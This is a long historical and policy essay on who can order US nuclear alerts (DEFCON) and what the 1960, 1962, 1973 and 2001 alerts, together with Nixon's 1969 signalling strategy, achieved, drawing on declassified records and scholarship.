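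Responding to a warning can also make matters worse. In 1941, Stalin avoided defensive measures that might provoke Germany, and Germany attacked anyway. Grabo thought that when nuclear weapons were involved, leaders might reasonably fear provoking a war more than they feared a surprise attack. An alert could lead the other side to prepare too, and analysts might then report those preparations as new evidence that it planned to attack. Grabo therefore wanted governments to tell their analysts about their own military moves, so that the analysts could recognize when the other side was reacting to those moves.

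## Who can raise United States alert levels?

Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons, but other people can put the forces that carry them on alert. On September 11, 2001, the defense secretary put the whole military on alert and briefed the president roughly half an hour later. In 1973, a group of officials also raised the alert level at a meeting that Nixon did not attend. Commanders can also raise readiness within their own commands, up to limits that are mostly secret.

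### What the law covers

The president's sole authority over nuclear use rests on the constitutional role of commander in chief and on executive branch procedures, and no statute spells it out. Title 10 of the United States Code, which governs the armed forces, has no rule about who may declare a DEFCON, but it puts the defense secretary in charge of the Defense Department under the president's direction. Unless the president directs otherwise, orders go from the president to the secretary and then to the combatant commanders, who each run the forces in one region or, like the head of STRATCOM, forces with one function. A secretary can therefore raise readiness under the general power to direct the forces, unless the president has forbidden it.

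Pentagon policy similarly requires the nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system to support the president in commanding nuclear weapons, and either the president or the secretary of defense in directing the combatant commands.

The Joint Chiefs do not command forces, although histories often describe them as ordering alerts. A 1958 law made them a staff that assists the defense secretary, according to the official history from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2000). They usually recommend a level and then send out the order once the secretary agrees. As the Cuban missile crisis wound down, for example, Taylor (1962) told the secretary in *Memorandum from General Taylor to McNamara, December 26* that the Chiefs thought forces committed to Cuba could return to roughly normal readiness. The secretary had approved an earlier reduction that took effect in November.

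On a DEFCON order, combatant commanders may go beyond their prepared plans and take extra steps for readiness and defense, within limits, according to Smithsonian magazine. Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues (1975), in *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972*, found that the Joint Chiefs controlled Strategic Air Command in its early years more tightly than other commands because of its nuclear mission. Its commander, General Power, still sent an uncoded message about the 1962 alert. Commanders can also decide against an alert. During Able Archer 83, General Billy Minter, who commanded US Air Forces in Europe, did not raise readiness after Perroots, the command's intelligence chief, advised against it.

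### The alert conference and the order

The most detailed public description of the procedure is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Emergency Action Procedures* (1979), revised in April 1984. The Pentagon has released both editions with most of the text removed. In the 1984 chapter on alerts, censors deleted all the text under the heading "Authority to Declare". They also deleted a table showing who had to approve each kind of alert message.

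The surviving fragments show roughly how an alert would have worked:

1. Officials confer by telephone. The 1979 edition has a "LERTCON" (alert condition) conference, separate from the conferences for assessing a threat or responding to a missile attack.
2. The Joint Chiefs send an emergency action message, the type of message they also use for nuclear execution orders, to the commanders concerned.
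3. The commanders acknowledge it and pass orders down to their units. For one type of message in the alert chapter, code-named Red Rocket, certain recipients had to report by voice to the Pentagon's command center by the fastest means available. The instructions took effect at a stated time, in Greenwich Mean Time so that nobody confused time zones.

Censors removed the list of participants in the alert conference. The procedures manual went to the heads of the major commands, the National Security Agency and the duty officers at the command centers. They are plausible participants, but not everyone who received the manual necessarily joined the call. Under one set of declassified White House instructions, the national security adviser could join an emergency conference if a commander declared or requested DEFCON 1.

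Missile crews received the alert order as a warbling tone, a spoken warning and then a coded message. In October 1973, Bruce Blair and a fellow officer decoded the message with binders and grease pencils, and checked it with the other launch centers in their squadron.

The two editions differ on who gives the most urgent orders. In the 1979 edition, orders to carry out the nuclear war plan "and other time-sensitive operations" came from the National Command Authorities, meaning the president and the defense secretary "or their duly deputized alternates or successors". In the 1984 edition, they came from the president. The ordinary chain of command ran through the secretary in both editions. It is unclear whether the Joint Chiefs counted an alert as a time-sensitive operation.

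Since 1984, Congress has strengthened the combatant commanders and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs (1986), Strategic Air Command has closed (1992), and the Pentagon has stopped using the term "National Command Authorities" (2002). The current procedures are classified. The old ones are good evidence that alerts had their own conference and messages, but weak evidence about who could approve an alert today.

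### Why the Joint Chiefs created DEFCON

Until 1959, each command had its own readiness conditions. Officers realized that these differences could cause "great confusion and misinterpretation" in an emergency, according to NORAD's history of that year. The differences had already caused mix-ups in a joint air defense exercise called Top Hand. The Joint Chiefs approved a uniform scale on August 25, 1959, and it took effect on November 1.

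NORAD was a special case because it belonged to both the United States and Canada. Under an agreement that took effect that October, the two countries' chiefs of staff had to consult their political leaders and agree before raising NORAD's readiness in a period of international tension, if "factors of overriding political significance" were involved. They also had to agree on whether to tell the public, and in what words. NATO had its own alert system. The American procedures included a table matching NATO's alert levels to the American ones, but censors deleted it.

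Canada had good reason to want a say, because another 1959 agreement let American interceptors carry nuclear air-to-air rockets into Canadian airspace once NORAD's commander declared "Air Defense Readiness", which corresponded to DEFCON 1. In Alaska, the Joint Chiefs let interceptors fly with the same rockets at lower levels of increased readiness. An alert could therefore relax the peacetime rules on where crews could take nuclear weapons, though it did not authorize anyone to fire them.

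### Gates's midnight alert, May 1960

The first use of DEFCON came about six months later, according to the National Security Archive's *Alerts, Crises, and DEFCONs* (2021). The Soviet Union had shot down an American U-2 spy plane on May 1, 1960, and two weeks later President Eisenhower was in Paris for a summit with Khrushchev. On the night of Sunday, May 15, the Americans learned what Khrushchev planned to say the next morning. Defense Secretary Thomas Gates, also in Paris, concluded that Khrushchev meant to wreck the summit. At about midnight Gates asked for a "quiet increase in command readiness", mainly in communications and without public notice if possible. The alert began several hours before the summit publicly collapsed.

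Gates defended the decision on June 2 in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Hearing Regarding Summit Conference of May, 1960 and Incidents Relating Thereto* (1960). Nobody had asked for an alert, and Gates had not consulted the National Security Council, but he had told Eisenhower and Secretary of State Christian Herter before sending the order. When the chairman pressed him, Gates said that Herter "did not register any disapproval".

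Advance notice of a hostile speech prompted this alert. Gates had no information that Soviet forces were mobilizing and did not expect a surprise attack. With the president and both secretaries overseas, he wanted to check that their communications worked and to be able to raise readiness further if the situation got worse.

Gates described this as a communications test that moved no forces. Burr and Kimball describe it as a rise from DEFCON 4 to DEFCON 3. Both descriptions may be fair, because the Joint Chiefs turned Gates's request into instructions for commands around the world, and each command interpreted them separately. Some went further than Gates had anticipated, and in one or two places officers called in off-duty pilots to put about two more aircraft on alert.

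The two aircraft had little military significance, but Gates had asked for a discreet check, and reporters were asking about the resulting alert by the time he flew home. Afterwards, the Joint Chiefs recommended holding no-notice alerts more often.

### DEFCON 3 on September 11, 2001

On September 11, the Pentagon's command center opened an emergency conference call at 9:29 a.m. without Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld. After a hijacked airliner hit the building, he went out to the parking lot to help with the rescue. At 10:35 he confirmed that he was on the call, and at 10:43 participants heard that he had decided to raise the alert level to DEFCON 3.

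A minute later Vice President Dick Cheney asked Rumsfeld to check the decision with President George W. Bush, who was away from Washington. At 10:45 the command center told everyone to hold off, then reinstated the order a minute later. According to the 9/11 Commission, Rumsfeld had consulted Defense Department directives and concluded that the secretary had the authority to give the order. Rumsfeld briefed Bush at 11:15.

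This is probably the best public evidence that a secretary can order a worldwide alert alone. But it is only one official's reading of the rules in an emergency, and the vice president evidently thought the president should have a say.

DEFCON 3 also brought measures that had little to do with hijackers. It closed the blast doors at NORAD's Cheyenne Mountain complex and started "continuity of government" procedures that limited where the president and vice president could go.

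### Changing posture without a DEFCON order

Officials can also change what nuclear forces are doing without changing the DEFCON level. When a gunman wounded President Reagan in March 1981, the defense secretary had Strategic Air Command's crews stay closer to their aircraft but apparently left the level unchanged, according to *DEFCON Diaries* (2014).

Presidents can raise alert levels in public. On August 1, 2025, Donald Trump posted on social media that he had ordered two "Nuclear Submarines" to move to "the appropriate regions". He was responding to Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chair of Russia's security council, who had written about Russia's nuclear strike capabilities the day before, according to Semafor's *Trump moves two nuclear submarines following 'highly provocative' Russia statements* (2025). The two men had been insulting each other online for days. Trump wrote that the move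 was "just in case" Medvedev's statements were more than words, as quoted in Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Trump deploys two nuclear submarines* (2025).

All American submarines run on nuclear power, but only some carry nuclear missiles. Trump did not specify in his post whether he meant the nuclear-armed ones, and the navy and the Pentagon declined to comment. Security analysts cited in Reuters' *Trump orders nuclear submarines moved after Russian 'provocative statements'* (2025) called the announcement a rhetorical escalation but not necessarily a military one, since the United States already had deployed submarines that could strike Russia.

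Smith, Volskyi and Lukovenko (2025) pointed out in *Trump Deploys Nuclear Submarines in Row With Russia* that officials rarely discuss submarine movements in public. Russia had little chance of confirming the deployment Trump announced because it cannot reliably track submerged submarines. A DEFCON order, by contrast, requires every command under it to act, and an adversary can observe some of those actions. If presidents often announce movements that nobody can confirm, other governments may start to ignore the announcements, including serious ones.

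### Should fewer people have this authority?

Speed is one reason to let several people order an alert. Bombers need hours to get ready, and time spent looking for the president would delay them further. The president may also be unconscious or dead. American command links were "deeply vulnerable to nuclear attack" for decades, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Pentagon History Provides Hair-Raising Scenarios of U.S. Vulnerabilities to Nuclear Attack* (2012). Eisenhower's government prepared for nuclear retaliation without a new presidential order if communications failed, as the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* shows. It would be strange to let a general retaliate in those circumstances but not get the bombers ready beforehand.

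A foreign government will probably treat an American alert as a decision by the United States, whoever ordered it. Soviet intelligence officers who noticed pilots hurrying back to base in May 1960 could not have known that Gates wanted only a communications check, and might reasonably have concluded that Eisenhower was answering Khrushchev with a threat. A general responsible for bombers has a strong incentive to protect them and may not know what diplomats are trying to do that night.

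Much depends on the harm a delay would do. Submarines at sea could retaliate even after a surprise attack, so waiting an hour for the president would mainly put bombers at risk. The case for acting quickly is much stronger for local protection, such as extra guards at a base, which commanders can order without loading any bombs.

A sensible rule might let commanders decide on local protection but require the president's approval to load bombers or send extra missile submarines to sea, except when nobody can reach the president. Someone would still have to decide when that exception applied. On September 11, Rumsfeld could reach Bush within about half an hour but did not think the alert order should wait.

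Such a rule would also not prevent alerts that presidents want. Nixon ordered the secret alert of 1969 over resistance from the military, and Trump made the submarine announcement of 2025. The 1959 agreement with Canada provided a different check by requiring political leaders in both countries to agree before NORAD raised its readiness. But it covered only NORAD, and a president who wanted to send a threat could use bombers or submarines instead.

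## What did the American alerts of 1962 and 1973 do?

American officials ordered worldwide alerts partly to send the Soviet Union a message during the crises over Cuba in October 1962 and the Middle East in October 1973. Both times Moscow then did roughly what Washington wanted, and in 1973 the officials who ordered the alert concluded that it had worked. Evidence from the Soviet side suggests that the alerts had less influence than they appeared to. In 1962 Nikita Khrushchev had several other reasons to give way, and in 1973 Leonid Brezhnev does not seem to have planned the intervention the alert was meant to prevent.

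### Cuba, 1962: photographs and a forecast

On October 14, 1962, an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in western Cuba, and President Kennedy heard about them two days later. American estimates of how soon the missiles could be fired then got shorter, according to the Association of Air Force Missileers' *Cuban Crisis Chronology* (2012). On October 16, a CIA photo analyst did not think the missiles were ready to fire. By October 18, intelligence committees thought Soviet crews could probably launch the medium-range missiles within 18 hours, and an estimate two days later cut this to eight. Nobody could confirm that nuclear warheads had arrived, so Kennedy's advisers assumed they had.

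This was unusually solid evidence by the standards of strategic warning, but it did not show that the Soviet Union was preparing to attack. The case for a worldwide alert depended on a forecast of how Moscow would respond to American pressure. Intelligence analysts predicted that a total blockade of Cuba would "almost certainly" bring strong Soviet pressure somewhere else, and that attacking the island would make military retaliation even more likely. Kennedy chose a limited blockade, which he called a quarantine, and American forces went on alert largely because it might provoke the Soviet Union.

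### The decision to go to DEFCON 3

On the evening of October 19, U. Alexis Johnson of the State Department and Paul Nitze of the Pentagon drew up a timetable of diplomatic and military steps, including higher alert levels. They timed each step relative to "P Hour", when Kennedy would go on television to tell the country about the missiles.

Some preparations began before Kennedy had decided what to do. On October 20 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara reportedly telephoned the Pentagon to have four tactical squadrons readied for an air strike on Cuba, although he favored a blockade. He told an official who overheard the call that if Kennedy rejected the blockade, there would be no time to ready the squadrons later.

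The National Security Archive has published a memorandum, apparently from October 22, that proposed going to DEFCON 3 worldwide that day. The author wanted to do this "without causing undue public notice" but also expected it to warn the Soviet Union and China clearly, as the author thought American readiness had done in earlier crises over Lebanon and Taiwan. These aims are hard to combine because, even if officials keep an alert out of press releases, the movements that foreign intelligence services are supposed to notice may be just as obvious to a reporter living near the base.

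At 2:14 p.m. on October 22 the Joint Chiefs told the State Department that American forces worldwide would go to DEFCON 3 at 7 p.m., when Kennedy was due to speak.

Europe was the one large exception. The Joint Chiefs ordered General Lauris Norstad, who commanded NATO's forces there, to try to persuade the allies to adopt a similar posture, but let him use his discretion. The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, argued strongly against "mobilizing" in Europe. Norstad also had a personal message from Kennedy about keeping the alliance together, and he knew that the United States might lose European support over an alert. He decided not to raise the readiness of European forces, and the US Air Forces in Europe did not go to DEFCON 3 either.

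Because of Norstad's restraint, if the Soviet Union had retaliated against West Berlin, as many of Kennedy's advisers feared, the forces closest to the fighting would have had no extra preparation. But Moscow had most reason to fear preparations by those same forces, and Norstad could still have changed his mind if the Soviet Union had moved.

### Strategic Air Command at DEFCON 2

At noon on October 22, before the speech, SAC began keeping an eighth of its B-52s in the air at all times, with a new bomber taking off whenever another landed. It also began scattering 183 older B-47 bombers to 33 civilian and military airfields. Air Defense Command moved 162 interceptors to 16 bases in nine hours and, for the first time, armed all of its aircraft with nuclear weapons. The navy sent its Polaris missile submarines from port to their stations.

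SAC went to DEFCON 2 two days later, but accounts differ about who was responsible. Sherwin (2020) writes in *Gambling with armageddon* that General Thomas Power, SAC's commander, made the move at 10 a.m. on October 24, just as the quarantine took effect. According to the Association of Air Force Missileers, the Joint Chiefs directed SAC to make it. The National Security Archive's *The Pentagon during the Cuban Missile Crisis* traces the move to a proposal by General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force chief of staff, for a "maximum readiness posture", which SAC translated into DEFCON 2. These accounts are compatible if LeMay proposed the move, the Chiefs directed it and Power gave the order to the bomber and missile crews.

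Sources disagree on when SAC went to DEFCON 2. Burr's *Declassified SAC History Recounts Nuclear and Intelligence Operations during Cuban Missile Crisis* puts it within hours of Kennedy's speech on October 22. But according to the National Security Archive's *US Nuclear Weapons Posture During Cold War* (2020), a memorandum by LeMay documents the decision for DEFCON 2 on October 24, the date most accounts use. The earlier date may reflect how much SAC was already doing under DEFCON 3.

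The best source for the numbers is SAC's own history of the crisis, Historical Study No. 90. The researchers who requested it waited more than 18 years for the Air Force to finish its review, and the released copy still has passages missing. By October 24, as Burr reports from it, SAC had these forces ready to strike Soviet targets:

| Force | Number ready |
|---|---|
| Bombers | 1,436 |
| of which in the air at any moment | 65 |
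| Long-range missiles | 145 |
| Nuclear weapons on all of them | about 2,900 |

Only about one ready bomber in 22 was in the air. Even so, to keep those 65 bombers up, SAC had to launch one armed with nuclear weapons about every 22 minutes, day and night. According to Air Force Global Strike Command, each crew flew for 24 hours before another took over its route.

The missiles were less ready than the total suggests. Most were liquid-fueled Atlas and Titan models, and at DEFCON 2 their crews had done everything except load the propellants. Only a few of the new solid-fueled Minutemen were available, and contractors had to stay at the sites to keep them working.

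### Power's message, and what Kennedy knew

Until then the military had tried to be discreet. Power thought this was now a mistake and later wrote that it was "important for [the Soviets] to know" how ready SAC was. On his own authority, he sent his commanders an unencoded message so that Soviet listeners could understand it. In it, he said that SAC's plans were well prepared and that the alert was going smoothly.

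The wording was calm, and General Power did not reveal any war plans, but he had changed the purpose of the alert. The memorandum of October 22 had proposed a quiet increase in readiness that Soviet intelligence might notice. Two days later, Power announced a much larger one. If Kennedy had wanted to threaten Khrushchev in that way, he could have done it himself and decided what to offer at the same time.

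It is unclear whether Kennedy knew about the message, but he and his advisers certainly knew about the alert itself. Johnson and Nitze had planned for higher alert levels three days ahead, and the Joint Chiefs told the State Department when DEFCON 3 would begin. Burr and Kimball cite two White House staff memoranda dated October 24 as evidence of DEFCON 2, one addressed to McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser. So Kennedy's staff probably learned of SAC's move on the day it happened.

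Kennedy paid closer attention to the weapons in Europe. He seems to have worried more about an unauthorized missile launch than about what a general might say over the radio. On October 22 he had a personal message sent to the commanders of the American Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey, telling them to destroy or disable the missiles if anyone tried to fire them without his permission. Three days later he signed an order allowing crews to load multistage nuclear weapons, the more powerful kind, onto aircraft under Norstad's command.

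### What Moscow saw, and how the alert ended

Soviet leaders could learn about the American preparations from many sources, including Kennedy's speech, in which he threatened "a full retaliatory response" to any missile fired from Cuba. Soviet listeners may well have picked up Power's message, as he wanted. Soviet leaders raised their own forces' readiness, though not as far as the Americans did.

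The timing makes it hard to credit DEFCON 2 with the first Soviet retreat. By early morning on October 24, ships carrying military cargoes to Cuba appeared to be slowing down or changing course, and 16 of the 19 ships on their way turned back. This was before SAC went to DEFCON 2, which Sherwin puts at 10 a.m., and before Power sent his message. The ships could have been reacting to the blockade or to DEFCON 3.

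DEFCON 2 did not quickly change Khrushchev's mind about the missiles either. On the evening of October 24 he wrote to Kennedy that he would not tell Soviet captains to respect the blockade. The CIA reported on the morning of October 26 that construction at the missile sites was continuing without interruption. Kennedy told his advisers that day that the blockade alone would not get the missiles out, and that it would take an invasion or a trade.

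On October 28 Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the Soviet missiles from Cuba. Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and privately promised to remove the American missiles from Turkey.

The alert lasted much longer than the most dangerous part of the crisis. According to *Cuban Missile Crisis Nuclear Order of Battle* (Norris 2012), SAC stayed at DEFCON 2 until November 21, more than three weeks after Khrushchev's announcement. The dispersed B-47s were back at their home bases on November 24, and the return to DEFCON 4 came on November 27. Washington had reasons to wait, since Khrushchev had agreed to remove the missiles but had not yet done so. But waiting meant flying armed bombers for weeks when neither leader seemed to want a fight.

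### Did the 1962 alert help?

Katzenstein (2025), in *The Missiles of 1962*, argues that both leaders made concessions and that both feared a war neither had chosen. Katzenstein therefore rejects the account of Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, who said during the crisis that the two sides were "eyeball to eyeball" and that the other fellow had just blinked. If the Soviets alone had backed down, the alert might deserve a good deal of credit.

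That fear could still be a point in the alert's favor. Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote about nuclear strategy, described "the threat that leaves something to chance," in which a government pressures an opponent by raising the risk of a war neither wants. With 65 armed bombers always in the air, that risk was real. Burr and Kimball think that the possibility of accidents and miscalculations pushed both leaders to settle, and that DEFCON 2 symbolized the danger. On this view, the alert helped because it made the situation more dangerous, which is an uncomfortable reason to recommend another alert.

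The alert's effect on Khrushchev is also nearly impossible to separate from that of the other threats he faced. The United States had blockaded Cuba and gathered more than 100,000 combat troops in Florida for a possible invasion. It also had about 17 times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union, by Katzenstein's figure. That advantage had not stopped Khrushchev from sending the missiles, so it would be odd if readying more of the same weapons had persuaded him to remove them. The invasion force and the trade over Turkey bore more directly on his aims of protecting Cuba and improving the Soviet Union's position. The alert probably added to the pressure, but there is no good evidence that Khrushchev would have held out without it.

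### The Middle East, 1973: a letter and some real troop movements

By October 24, 1973, Israel was encircling Egypt's Third Army, with its 20,000 soldiers and 200 tanks, on the east bank of the Suez Canal. A ceasefire was supposed to have stopped the fighting two days earlier. Henry Kissinger had negotiated it in Moscow and then secretly let the Israelis know they could keep going past the deadline, according to documents in the National Security Archive's *Kissinger Gave Green Light for Israeli Offensive Violating 1973 Cease-Fire* (2003). Kissinger expected them to continue for only a few hours, but they took his message as permission to finish the encirclement.

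At 9:35 p.m. the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, telephoned Kissinger and read out a letter from Brezhnev to President Nixon. Brezhnev proposed that American and Soviet troops enforce the ceasefire together. If the United States would not do this, he wrote, Moscow would have to consider "taking appropriate steps unilaterally".

The letter added to military evidence described in *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, an official history by the Pentagon's OSD Historical Office. Besides putting the seven airborne divisions on alert, the Soviet Union had suddenly stopped its airlift of supplies to the Arab armies, possibly to save the aircraft for troops. A heavy sealift continued and could have been bringing equipment for those troops. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger later added that the Soviet fleet in the Mediterranean had doubled.

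All of these signs suggested intervention, but they were not independent. A government trying to look as if it might intervene would alert its paratroopers and free its transport planes, just as a government that meant to intervene would. The letter was the new development on the night of October 24. The airlift had stopped days earlier, and no one had ordered a worldwide alert then.

American intelligence had also detected a Soviet ship bound for Egypt that it suspected of carrying nuclear weapons. JTA, a news agency, reported that this triggered the alert, citing declassified CIA briefings that had been reviewed by Tim Naftali, a historian and former director of Nixon's presidential library. The ship may well have made officials more nervous, but it seems safer to treat it as background than as the trigger. The Pentagon history, which draws on an admiral's notes of the meeting that night,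 does not mention it among the evidence they discussed. Schlesinger did not mention it to reporters either, though he might have left out secret intelligence in any case.

### The meeting without Nixon

Kissinger was both secretary of state and national security adviser. Shortly after Dobrynin's call he asked Alexander Haig, Nixon's chief of staff, whether to wake the president. Haig said no. Nixon had been distraught on the telephone earlier that evening about the Watergate scandal, over which Congress was moving toward impeachment, and Kissinger agreed that Nixon was in no state to take part. Burr and Kimball write that Nixon was drunk. The Pentagon history mentions reports of heavy drinking in the days before but describes him that night only as distraught and then asleep.

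Kissinger planned to hold the meeting at the State Department, but Haig wanted it at the White House, and Kissinger gave in. The Pentagon historians see a legal and political advantage in the move, because at the White House Kissinger could act as national security adviser, with a better claim to be acting for the president.

The meeting began at about 10:40 p.m. in the Situation Room. Those present included Schlesinger, Joint Chiefs chairman Admiral Thomas Moorer, and CIA director William Colby. No elected official was there. The vice president had resigned two weeks earlier, and Congress had not yet confirmed his replacement.

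Kissinger wondered aloud whether the Soviet Union had been planning this all along, and he thought Watergate had tempted Moscow to try it. He had already told Haig that the Soviets would not have "taken on a functioning president". Moorer warned that the Middle East was the worst place in the world to fight the Soviet Union, since the allies would probably not help. When Kissinger suggested telling the Israelis to attack the Third Army if Soviet troops landed, Moorer objected that this would give Moscow an excuse to intervene.

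They decided on a worldwide move to DEFCON 3, and Moorer issued the order at Schlesinger's direction at 11:41 p.m., about two hours after Dobrynin read out the letter. In 1962, Kennedy's advisers had more than a week between the first photographs and DEFCON 3.

Kissinger wanted the Soviets to notice the alert and the American public not to. Moorer assured him that it could be done discreetly. This amazed Schlesinger, because air defense units relied heavily on reservists, whose families would answer the calls ordering them back to base. Shortly after midnight, to make sure that Moscow noticed, the group also sent two more aircraft carriers to join the one south of Crete, alerted the 82nd Airborne Division and called B-52s back from Guam.

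Schlesinger later recalled that Haig kept leaving the room and coming back to say what the president had or had not agreed to. The Pentagon historians doubt that Haig was consulting Nixon. They suggest that he was pretending to, for the others' benefit, or that Schlesinger misremembered in a way that protected the idea of presidential control. Nixon approved the steps the next morning, and on October 26 he told reporters that he had ordered the alert himself "shortly after midnight". Moorer's order would already have been on its way by that hour.

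### Thirty-eight hours at SAC

Strategic Air Command's *Chronology Middle East Crisis* (1973) follows the alert almost hour by hour. Censors removed most of the numbers, and for years they even removed the word DEFCON. These are the main entries, converted from Greenwich time to Washington time:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| **October 25** | |
| 12:30 a.m. | SAC logs the worldwide order from the Joint Chiefs and alerts its units about 12 minutes later |
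| Shortly before 1 a.m. | The Joint Chiefs order every B-52G on Guam back to the United States |
| 3:15 a.m. | SAC tells crews to return to their alert quarters once their aircraft are in position |
| 3:37 a.m. | The Joint Chiefs explain the Soviet message to commanders |
| 5:10–5:15 a.m. | SAC tells reconnaissance units not to recall people from leave, and bomber units to keep sending aircraft for scheduled maintenance |
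| 6 a.m. | SAC tells its bases to make no comment to the press |
| From 7:30 a.m. | SAC orders extra missile controllers to Vandenberg, its missile test base in California, and sends warhead maintenance teams out from other bases |
| Early afternoon | The first B-52Gs take off from Guam |
| 7:27–9:24 p.m. | SAC cancels missile shipments, recalls the warhead teams and stops sending advance parties to dispersal airfields |
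| **October 26** | |
| 3 p.m. | SAC reports that its alert force is back to normal |
| 7:16 p.m. | SAC lets units stand down the extra aircraft they had readied |

Commanders had been on alert for about three hours before the Joint Chiefs told them why. Even then, Moorer said only that the American reply was not yet firm but would include a signal of higher readiness. The reply, in Nixon's name, went out at 5:40 a.m. and warned of "incalculable consequences" if the Soviet Union acted alone. A bomber crew that had only the first order could not have known whether the alert was a diplomatic signal or preparation for war.

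Steve Winkle, a B-52 navigator on Guam, at first thought it was another drill, but he was struck that the senior officers who usually watched the drills were missing. The room went silent when the briefing officer announced DEFCON 3, Winkle told Smithsonian magazine. His crew then prepared two more bombers for other crews and stood alert on a third.

Missiles needed much less work because most were on alert on any ordinary day. The National Security Archive notes that 99.5 percent of American land-based missiles were on high alert during the crisis. SAC did not try to ready five launch sites in Wyoming that it was about to hand over to contractors for modernization.

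SAC also seems to have treated the alert as a precaution from early on. It kept sending bombers away for overhaul, which it would hardly have done if it expected war within days. By the evening of October 25 it was already canceling some preparations, although the official alert lasted most of another day.

### The bombers from Guam

SAC's most visible step was to recall the B-52s that had been on Guam for the war in Southeast Asia. It reported 71 aircraft on the move (the Pentagon history gives 75), with 26 going to Barksdale in Louisiana and 15 each to bases in Washington State, California and Georgia. Although its meaning was less clear than it looked, the recall suggested that the United States was gathering its bombers for a nuclear war.

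But SAC had already wanted the B-52s back. Nearly two weeks before the alert, its commander, General John Meyer, cited the uncertain situation in the Middle East and recommended to Moorer that about 100 of them return from the western Pacific to rebuild combat-ready units at home. Meyer got most of what he had asked for through the alert.

The bombers also came back too late to matter in the crisis. The first ones left Guam about 12 hours after the order. The crews then had to prepare for their nuclear missions again, and their units did not have all their required aircraft back on alert until November 8, according to Strategic Air Command's history of that fiscal year. If the Soviet Union had landed troops in Egypt on October 25, these 71 bombers would have been more useful as a signal than as a military force.

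### What Moscow saw in 1973

Soviet intelligence and the American press detected the 1973 alert immediately. Kissinger heard the alert reported on the radio after three hours' sleep.

The allies were angry about the 1973 alert. According to the Pentagon history, Washington consulted only Britain beforehand, and it may not have done even that. The record of Kissinger's call to the British ambassador about the alert, which Burr (2009) published, is timed at 1:03 a.m., more than an hour after Moorer's order. Most NATO governments had no chance to object. Macmillan and others had one in 1962, which is why Norstad was able to keep European forces out of that alert.

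In Moscow, some members of the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, wanted to respond by mobilizing Soviet forces. Brezhnev refused. He thought troubles at home might be straining Nixon's nerves and said, "Let him cool down and explain the nuclear alert first." The Soviet Union sent no troops to Egypt. Later on October 25, the UN Security Council called for a lasting ceasefire, with UN observers and peacekeepers to monitor it.

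Schlesinger asked Kissinger that day whether to lower the alert level. Kissinger told him to wait until midnight, because lowering it right after the UN vote would make the alert look like a pressure tactic. SAC returned to normal the following afternoon, but the Mediterranean fleet stayed at DEFCON 3 until mid-November.

### Did the 1973 alert deter the Soviet Union?

The officials who ordered the 1973 alert thought it had worked. Kissinger told Schlesinger by telephone that it had been a success. Schlesinger told reporters that it had "scotched whatever myths may have developed" about whether the United States could still act firmly during Watergate. But he also said at the same press conference that the two countries had been very far from a confrontation, which makes it harder to see what the alert had averted. Nixon, who was fighting for his job, called the episode the most difficult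 crisis since Cuba and credited his relationship with Brezhnev for the peaceful outcome.

The Soviet evidence weighs against this view. Several Politburo members drafted the letter, and Brezhnev himself added the threat to act alone. According to the OSD Historical Office, the threat was a bluff to push the Americans into enforcing the ceasefire jointly, and the Soviet Union had no serious plans to intervene. The idea that the Soviets were exploiting Nixon's weakness was also wrong, because Politburo members barely understood Watergate and could not imagine how such a small matter might bring down a president. Brezhnev was aggrieved because he suspected, largely correctly, that Kissinger had betrayed the agreement they made in Moscow by letting the Israelis keep fighting.

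The alert might have stopped a bluff from turning into a real intervention. If Israel had destroyed the Third Army the next day, Brezhnev would have been under pressure to respond, and the alert might have made him more careful about how. But the Security Council vote and the end of the fighting removed most of the reason to intervene. The most direct evidence of the alert's effect in Moscow is that it led some of Brezhnev's colleagues to propose mobilizing. If he had agreed, Washington might well have concluded that the threat had been genuine.

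Burr and Kimball call the alert an overreaction. Whether they are right depends partly on what Kissinger's group knew at the time, and the group could not read the Politburo's minutes. It had an explicit threat from the Soviet leader and accurate reports of troops and aircraft that could have carried it out, so it was reasonable to take the threat seriously. It is harder to see why that required a worldwide nuclear alert. The group was alerting the carriers and the 82nd Airborne anyway, and those forces were relevant to a Soviet landing in Egypt in a way that bombers in New Hampshire were not. Kissinger could also have pressed the Israelis to stop, which was what Brezhnev wanted and what the United States had already agreed to in Moscow.

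The record of that night does not support some critics' suspicion at the time that the White House had staged the alert to distract people from Watergate. Kissinger was trying to hide the alert from the public and was furious when it leaked. Watergate did influence the group, which wanted to do something dramatic because it feared that Moscow saw a crippled president.

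## What did Nixon's secret alert of 1969 achieve?

In October 1969 Richard Nixon secretly raised the readiness of American nuclear forces purely to send a signal. Nobody in Washington expected a Soviet attack on the United States, and the two countries were not in a public crisis. The alerts of 1962 and 1973, by contrast, were prompted by Soviet actions. Nixon probably hoped to frighten Moscow into helping him end the Vietnam War, and if so, the alert failed.

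### The madman theory

Nixon thought that threats would work better if his opponents believed he might be irrational enough to carry them out, an idea known as the madman theory. A sane leader's nuclear threat against a country that can retaliate is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be close to suicide. But a leader acting on emotion might carry it out anyway, as the political scientists Pauly and McDermott point out. In 1972 Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, told a Pentagon official that Nixon's strategy was to "push so many chips into the pot" that the other side would think "we might be 'crazy'".

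Burr and Kimball (2015), in *Nixon Wanted the "Other Side" to Think He and Kissinger "Might be Crazy"*, trace the idea behind the alert to the Korean War. Nixon had been vice president to Dwight Eisenhower, who believed he had ended that war in 1953 by warning China, through the Indian prime minister, that he would use nuclear weapons. In 1965, State Department officials looked for the warning but found only vaguer messages, such as a remark that the United States would probably make a "stronger" military effort if the talks failed. Burr and Kimball doubt that these messages mattered much to China, so Nixon may have learned from a threat that did not end the war.

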